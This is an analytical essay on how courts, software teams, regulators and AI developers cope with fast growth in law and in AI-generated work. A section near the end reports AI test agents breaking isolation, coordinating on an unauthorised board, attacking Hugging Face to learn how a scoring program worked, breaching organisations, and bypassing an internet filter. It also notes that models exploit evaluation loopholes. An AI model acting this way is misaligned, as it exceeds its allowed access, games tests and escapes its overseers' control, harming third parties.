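Rich places tend to have a lot of law. Law may help people get rich, or a larger economy may give legislators more to regulate. Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2023), in *More Laws, More Growth?*, tried to separate these two explanations using the laws that American states passed between 1965 and 2012. They counted provisions, such as duties, permissions and prohibitions, rather than pages, using software that analyses the grammar of each sentence.

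Their method relies on the fact that states copy one another's laws. For each state and two-year period they calculated

Z = Σₖ shareₖ × growthₖ

Here shareₖ is topic *k*'s share of the state's own laws from 1955 to 1964, and growthₖ is the average growth of new law on that topic in the other 49 states. For example, when banking laws spread across the country, states that had already legislated a lot on banking tended to add less than states that had legislated little. Ash and colleagues assume that such differences are unrelated to how well a state's own economy is doing, so they can use them to estimate the effect of law on economic growth.

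They found that 10 per cent more new law raised growth in output per head by about 0.15 percentage points, when average growth was 3.1 per cent over a two-year period. As a check, they looked for an effect of the next period's laws on growth in the present one and found none. The estimate is imprecise, however. In the basic analysis, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.34 points.

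Provisions in sentences with words such as "if" and "unless" had about four times the average effect. Ash and colleagues attribute this to investment. A supplier may hesitate to build a specialised machine for one customer if nobody knows how the state will apply its waste rules. A law that sets out what will happen in each case removes some of that risk. Consistent with this explanation, the benefit was largest in industries that depend on specialised suppliers, and it grew with local economic uncertainty.

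These results don't support making laws longer. When Ash and colleagues counted words instead of provisions, the effect was not statistically significant. New law also helped less where a state already had detailed law, as Tainter's falling marginal returns would predict. And the provision count includes provisions that repeal or loosen older rules, so some of the benefit may have come from deregulation. The 2025 version of the paper, in the *Journal of Political Economy*, keeps the main finding that more legislation raised growth at the margin.

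By contrast, Dawson and Seater (2013), in *Federal regulation and aggregate economic growth*, concluded that federal regulation, measured in pages, slowed American economic growth by about 2 percentage points a year from 1949 to 2005. Without that effect, the economy would have been roughly three times as large by the end of the period. No large country with lighter regulation has become close to three times as rich as the United States, so the estimate is hard to believe. The number of pages also rose through most of the period, so data from one country can't easily separate its effect from that of other changes, such as the slowdown in productivity after the early 1970s.

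Coffey and colleagues had a better design because they compared 22 industries with different amounts of regulation between 1977 and 2012. They estimated that the economy would have been about 25 per cent larger in 2012 if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level, according to a summary by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that favours free markets. That is a difference of about $13,000 per person, or about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. But regulators often write rules after an industry gets into trouble, as they did for banks after the financial crisis, so the trouble may explain both the rules and the slower growth. Economic output also leaves out much of what people want from regulation, such as cleaner air and fewer deaths at work.

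Much of the conflict may come from studying different kinds of law. Ash and colleagues measured the effect of state laws that legislators could copy after seeing how they worked elsewhere, and legislators are more likely to copy successful laws. Dawson and Seater measured the total stock of federal regulation, good and bad. According to a VoxEU column about the state study, the result is likely to be specific to American states, and more detail may just mean more complexity where institutions are weaker. Ash and colleagues also cite research on Italy, where electoral incentives led politicians to pass too many laws, which hurt economic growth. On this evidence, the growth of law can help or harm an economy, and the amount of growth alone is a poor predictor of its effect.

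### How people coped, and who was left out

Lawyers responded to the growth of law mainly by specialising. Someone who practises only pension law has to master only a small part of the law. If the law doubles and the number of legal specialisms doubles too, each lawyer has no more to learn than before. Clients then bear the extra cost, since an employee whose divorce affects her pension may need two lawyers instead of one.

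Courts helped by settling contradictions as they came up, and in a few cases by rejecting laws for being too complicated. Boulet and colleagues report that France's Constitutional Council struck down an article of the 2006 budget that would have capped tax breaks, because the article was so complex that it infringed citizens' rights. Such rulings are a useful last resort, but they come after legislators have written the law, and a court can hardly review every article of a budget.

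Search tools reduced the work of finding the right rule. According to Katz and colleagues, all branches of the German government rely heavily on juris, a legal database company majority-owned by the state. But Koniaris and colleagues suggest that legal search engines steer judges and lawyers towards documents that are already cited often, which makes those documents even more prominent. This keeps a huge body of law manageable, but useful decisions that are little known may remain so.

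Officials also cope by not enforcing everything. Police ignore most minor traffic offences, and prosecutors drop cases that aren't worth a trial. Without this discretion, courts would have far more cases than they could hear. But people can't learn from the statute book which rules are enforced, and an official who dislikes someone can usually find a rule that person has broken.

For much of history, the law itself denied many people equal treatment. Hammurabi's penalties depended on whether the victim was free or a slave, and the Prussian code had different rules for nobles, townspeople and peasants. Publishing the laws did not always enable people to use them. According to Roman tradition, priests kept the correct forms for bringing a lawsuit secret until a clerk published them around 304 BC, a century and a half after the Twelve Tables.

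Today the barrier is more often money. A tenant whose landlord wrongly keeps a deposit of 600 euros will not spend 1,000 euros on a lawyer to get it back. Small businesses are at a similar disadvantage. If it costs 20,000 euros to find out what a new regulation requires, a firm with 5 employees pays 4,000 euros per employee and a firm with 5,000 pays 4 euros. Sahoo argues that complexity becomes a resource for those who can afford expertise, and that they have reason to defend it. The incentive is easy to see, but he gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. Court statistics don't measure it either, because they omit claims that people never brought.

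### Slow growth and sudden growth

Even American federal regulations, the fastest-growing body of law in the table, took about 22 years to double. In that time universities can train a new generation of lawyers, publishers can rewrite their handbooks and higher courts can settle many of the unclear points of law. Codification also depends on slow growth. Justinian's commission took three years to compile the Digest. In three years, a body of law growing by 2 per cent a year expands by about 6 per cent. At 30 per cent a year it would more than double, and the new code would be badly out of date when it took effect.

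The modern measurements therefore support a limited version of the adaptive view. Wealthy countries with trained lawyers, working courts and good records have coped with law growing by a few per cent a year, at least for people who could pay for legal help. We can't infer from these figures whether they could cope with growth ten times as fast.

Legal systems have sometimes changed suddenly. When Germany reunified on 3 October 1990, most West German law took effect immediately in the former East Germany. Eastern judges, officials and businesses had to learn an unfamiliar legal system while using it, and the courts kept working. But the law was already well developed, with textbooks and decades of court decisions, and western judges and officials moved east to help apply it. American states have a smaller version of this advantage when they copy a neighbour's successful law. The first country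 to face a new kind of dispute has nobody to copy, though others may be able to copy its solution later.

Researchers could test whether law has become harder to use, because old versions of statutes survive. They could ask trained volunteers to work out what someone had to do to open a bakery or claim a pension in 1994 and in 2018, and record how long they took and how many mistakes they made. If the volunteers used the same search tools for both years, any difference would come from the law. If they used the tools of each period, the results would show whether better tools had made up for the growth. Researchers also need to count additions and deletions separately. Katz and colleagues measured net growth, so a year in which legislators replaced a million words with a million others would look like no change, even though people would have had a lot to learn.

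Researchers studying fast growth in law could start with the courts of eastern Germany and of the countries that had to adopt a large body of European law before they joined the European Union in 2004. They could compare these with courts in places where the law changed more slowly, looking at delays, successful appeals and the number of people who abandoned good claims. If the courts facing rapid change recovered within a few years even where they had little outside help, that would be much stronger evidence of adaptability than the slow growth of statutes. If they recovered only where experienced judges arrived from elsewhere, that would suggest that courts can handle a sudden increase in law mainly when they have people who already know how to do so.

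## How institutions are coping with AI so far

People who can't afford a lawyer have begun using chatbots to write lawsuits, and American federal courts now face a sudden increase in work, with no experienced judges arriving from elsewhere to help. Software teams, regulators and AI developers are under similar strain. In each case, we need to know how much work arrives, how much people can handle properly, and what happens to the rest.

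### Lawsuits without lawyers

Anand Shah of MIT and Joshua Levy of the University of Southern California studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Thubron reports in *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* that people who represented themselves had long accounted for about 11 per cent of such cases, but that their share reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. That was 41,490 lawsuits, nearly double the average before AI, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A second study, *The New Pro Se*, found almost the same rise across about 2.8 million filings.

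The roughly 20,000 additional self-represented cases are still only about 8 per cent of the 247,000 or so non-prisoner cases that these figures imply for 2025. But by 2025, self-represented cases together were adding 158 per cent more entries to court records in their first six months than before AI. If the number of these cases nearly doubled, each one was producing roughly 30 per cent more entries.

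A court dismissed one Minnesota man's handwritten complaint in less than a month. Three months later he returned with a typed complaint and 50 further filings, which he had prepared with two chatbots. The court dismissed that case too, but only after staff had read, labelled and recorded every document. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, which collects such accounts, quotes a Washington state judge who said that people who once filed one or two motions "can file 10 motions in 20 minutes".

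Adding judges is harder than filing more motions. Congress passed a bill in 2024 to create 66 federal judgeships, but President Biden vetoed it. Several districts with the largest increases in self-represented cases, including Nebraska and Delaware, are also among those that most need new judges.

So far the courts seem to have absorbed the new cases. The Decoder reports that Shah and Levy found the length and outcomes of cases largely unchanged. These results are reassuring but early, because the slowest cases from 2025 haven't finished, and a court's delays can stay short until it is almost out of capacity. The new cases may also be unusually quick to decide. Self-represented plaintiffs lost 96 per cent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to research cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

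It is also unclear how much of the rise AI caused. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes an official at the National Center for State Courts, who notes that consumer debt and defaults rose over the same period. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* makes a similar objection and questions the reliability of the software Shah and Levy used to detect AI-written text. That software flagged 18 per cent of a sample of self-represented complaints from early 2026, up from 1 per cent in 2023. If such lawsuits have nearly doubled, the increase makes up almost half of the current total, so the flagged complaints can't account for all of it.

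The software may miss AI-written text that people have edited, though, and a chatbot can help someone decide to sue without writing the complaint. AI use may also be higher in state courts, which hear over 90 per cent of American civil cases. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of it in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, in two California counties.

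### Cheaper contracts and cheaper trials

Lawyers are adopting AI too, which could either add to the courts' work or reduce it. The economist Henry Thompson explains why in *AI and the law* (2024), using the example of Quincy, who buys a used van from Genevieve. Their contract can specify who pays if the battery dies. Each further clause takes lawyers' time and covers a less important problem, so Quincy and Genevieve stop adding clauses when the next one would cost more than it saves.

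AI makes contract clauses cheaper to write, so contracts should cover more problems and lead to fewer disputes. Thompson calls this the contracting effect. But AI also makes trials cheaper, so the parties lose less by leaving gaps for a court to fill. This is part of what Thompson calls the litigation effect, which increases the demand for courts.

Cheaper trials also make it harder to settle a dispute. Let *J* be the sum a court would award Quincy if he won. Let *p*_Q and *p*_G be Quincy's and Genevieve's estimates of his chance of winning, and *c*_Q and *c*_G what a trial would cost each of them. Quincy will accept no less than *p*_Q*J* − *c*_Q, and Genevieve will pay no more than *p*_G*J* + *c*_G. They can settle only if

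(*p*_Q − *p*_G)*J* ≤ *c*_Q + *c*_G

Suppose Quincy sues Genevieve for 10,000 dollars. He thinks he has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and she thinks he has a 50 per cent chance. If a trial costs each of them 1,500 dollars, he will accept as little as 5,500 and she will pay up to 6,500, so they can settle. If AI halves the cost of a trial, he will want at least 6,250 and she will pay at most 5,750, so they will go to court. If they agreed on the odds, they could settle however cheap the trial was. AI that predicts verdicts well might therefore keep some disputes out of court.

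Thompson expects less litigation over large infrastructure projects, where almost any gap in a contract is expensive, and more over mass consumer goods. For these predictions, he assumes for simplicity that AI's two effects, better contracts and cheaper trials, are about equally strong. He is more confident that cheaper trials should lead to more cases over accidents and defamation, where the parties usually have no contract for AI to improve.

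In *Hyperlaw* (2026), Thompson argues that more cases would help the law adapt by giving judges more opportunities to revise precedent. The common law took decades to adjust to railways, but it might adjust to driverless cars in a decade or less. This depends on judges having time to consider the cases carefully, and on the cases raising real legal questions. Fifty filings in a lawsuit that the court has no power to hear do not improve precedent. Thompson also thinks overwhelmed courts may raise their fees or restrict who can sue, which would keep out some cases that might have improved the law.

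*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies the idea of slow diffusion to lawyers. Rules against practising law without a licence may stop companies and charities from offering AI legal advice. Opponents in a lawsuit can use the time AI saves them to make more work for each other. One lawyers' association estimated that the parties hand over more than a thousand pages of documents for every page that appears at trial, even though computers have made documents much easier to search. Judges and clients also still need time to understand what the AI has written.

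A useful precedent comes from debt collection. American debt lawsuits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, as technology made it easy to buy old debts and sue over them. Some courts coped by passing cases to assistants or running courtrooms without a judge. More than 70 per cent of defendants lost because they never responded, even though many of the claims had no merit. The courts had run out of management capacity in the sense that they got through the cases without giving many of the people they ruled against a real hearing.

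Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the law professor Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold. Federal litigation has not risen nearly that much so far. If it did, moving all American spending on civil legal aid to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30 per cent. Reform of the legal profession has been uneven. Arizona lets people who aren't lawyers own legal businesses, and the number of businesses authorised under its scheme grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah tightened its scheme over the same period, and the number authorised there fell from 39 to 11.

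### More code than people can check

In software, researchers can see where the extra work goes, because programmers' tools record each step. Normally a programmer proposes a change, and a colleague reviews it before it goes into the program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of accepted changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

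The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The researchers attribute only part of this to AI. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same months gives an increase of about 1.5 times, though the researchers consider the exact size uncertain. They regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company they studied had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools.

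Across the company, the number of proposed changes rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The table applies the study's approximate percentages to a company that began with 1,000 changes a month.

| What happened to the changes | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 390 | 650 |
| A person approved without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
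| No person reviewed | 110 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 |

Human reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no human looked at grew ninefold. AI reviewers made up for much of this, and the share of changes they checked rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

The available measures of quality stayed roughly steady. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues call the acceptance rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent, so the share of changes never accepted rose from 9 to 15 per cent. They warn that their measures miss hidden defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. A low rate of reversals is also weaker evidence of quality when fewer people are looking for mistakes.

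Reviewing AI's work takes longer as well. Changes the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance, after allowing for their size. They didn't need more rounds of review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger study of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590. Developers who used AI to review code were no less likely to struggle with the volume of code to review. The most helpful measures were organisational, such as giving people time for reviews and making authors check their own changes first.

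Newman and colleagues asked developers how their work had changed, and 71 per cent said their reviews now concentrated more on questions such as design and purpose, while 14 per cent disagreed. This is an adaptation, since AI can catch many small faults and leave people to judge the rest. However, 50 per cent said that reviewing had become less useful for learning new approaches, and 28 per cent disagreed. That fits Hartzog and Silbey's worry that people will stop passing on skills. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

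In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how AI tools affect both the code developers write and the software they release. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similar developers from a year earlier. AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by as much as 180 per cent, the number of projects by 50 per cent and finished releases by 30 per cent. As Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers didn't calculate the most autonomous tools' effect on releases, so the 180 per cent includes those tools and the 30 per cent doesn't. This exaggerates the contrast, but the same pattern appears within a single type of tool. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741 per cent and releases by only 20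 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work that code still needs before release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor substitute for more human effort. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output *y* depends on code *x* and human effort *h* as follows:

*y* = (½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code (*x*) and human effort (*h*) both start at 1, output is 1. Increasing code by 180 per cent, to 2.8, raises output by only 24 per cent, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26 per cent. But if the firm raises code to 2.8 and also increases human effort by half, output rises by 80 per cent.

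These results support the view that AI's effects arrive more slowly than its abilities. They also suggest that consumers have gained little so far, because total use of new apps in four large marketplaces did not rise. The company that He and colleagues studied fits the outpacing argument better, because the extra code went into the product and people reviewed a smaller share of it. Human review slows AI's effects only while an organisation insists on it, and this company relaxed that requirement within months under pressure to produce more.

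Companies can at least decide how much code their staff submit, but open-source projects, much like courts, accept submissions from anyone. Scientific American reports that some projects have seen more low-quality AI submissions, which take up their core developers' time.

### Postponed duties and obsolete rules

Governments have struggled to prepare their own AI rules on time. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, was due to impose duties from 2 August 2026 on the providers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that firms needed were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The law postpones the duties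 to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

The delay shows a shortage of capacity, because legislators had created duties faster than standards bodies could explain how to meet them. Sixteen months is also a long time in AI, enough for four doublings at the rate reported for some tasks. But enforcing vague duties on schedule might have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety. The EU also changed its law within about eight months of the proposal, and added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. Legislators could therefore respond to new harms while behind on the original plan. The delay still harms people who face unfair automated decisions in the meantime.

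AI may also help governments remove outdated rules. In 2025 the San Francisco city attorney's office and Stanford's RegLab, a research group, used a language model to search the city's laws for requirements to write official reports, and found about 500. City staff reviewed the results, and the city attorney proposed dropping or changing more than a third of the requirements. One was for reports on newspaper racks that the city no longer had.

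A federal trial moved faster but had more trouble with errors. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that an AI tool had helped the American housing department make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. An employee told the newspaper that the tool had made several errors and sometimes misread the law. Judging whether a regulation goes beyond what its statute allows is much harder than identifying whether a section requires a report, so San Francisco's success doesn't show that AI can do it.

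Staff who review every rule the AI flags as obsolete will notice false alarms but not the obsolete rules it missed. They could estimate how many it missed by reading a random sample of the sections it didn't flag. If the AI passes over 20,000 sections, and staff read 400 of them and find two obsolete rules, it has probably missed around 100. With a sample this small, the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. Repeal then requires a vote, so a legislature with a longer list of obsolete rules may be held back by its own timetable.

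### AI developers lose control of their tests

OpenAI failed to contain its own AI agents in July 2026, although developers should be better placed than courts or legislatures to control AI because they know the technology and can switch it off. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

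The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

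A joint failure had seemed unlikely because the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Once they could communicate, one agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others, much as a hundred backups can fail together if they share a supplier nobody knew about.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped external hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses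 internet curbs* (September 2026). The company later dropped plans to release its next model in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

The developers failed to contain their agents, and in July OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own systems. The September incident suggests that the first repairs had not fixed the general weakness. But both companies paused work despite losing time in a competitive market, and OpenAI held back a product. Resuming work with the same arrangements would show resilience at most. The companies will have adapted if the pauses change how they train and test agents.

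Some proposals would go further than the companies' own repairs. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press describes it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have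 signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026).

Voluntary restraint is fragile because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. In February, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company still paused some work in August, so a written pledge is an imperfect guide to what a company will do after a serious scare. Outside evaluators would help most by detecting dangerous abilities, which is getting harder. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so these abilities may go unnoticed before release.

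### How to tell when capacity is falling behind

Backlogs are the easiest sign to measure. A court can divide the number of cases it finishes in a year by the number it receives. If the result stays below 100 per cent for several years, the backlog is growing. A software company can count the changes awaiting review, and a standards body can count its unfinished standards. But as the debt courts show, a steady backlog is good news only if the quality of decisions has not fallen.

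Error rates are harder to measure because people find more errors when they look more carefully. Random checks like those in the benefits office would help. A software company could recheck a sample of accepted changes, and a court could recheck judgments against people who never responded. If the share of serious mistakes rose while output grew, the extra output would be worth less than it appeared.

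The time people take to detect and correct errors determines how many errors are in force at once. When conditions are fairly stable, the average number is

uncorrected errors = new errors per month × (months to detect + months to correct)

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a month and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. If it takes three months to detect an error and one more to correct it, about 80 people are living with a wrong decision at any time. If AI triples the number of decisions while the error rate and appeals process stay the same, the figure rises to 240, even with no backlog. To bring it back to 80, the agency would have to detect and correct each error within about 40 days instead of four months.

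Few institutions publish these times, and an average can hide the errors that matter most. For AI developers, the most useful record would give the dates when each serious incident began, when someone noticed it, and when the company stopped it, and would note whether the company or the victim noticed first. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers.
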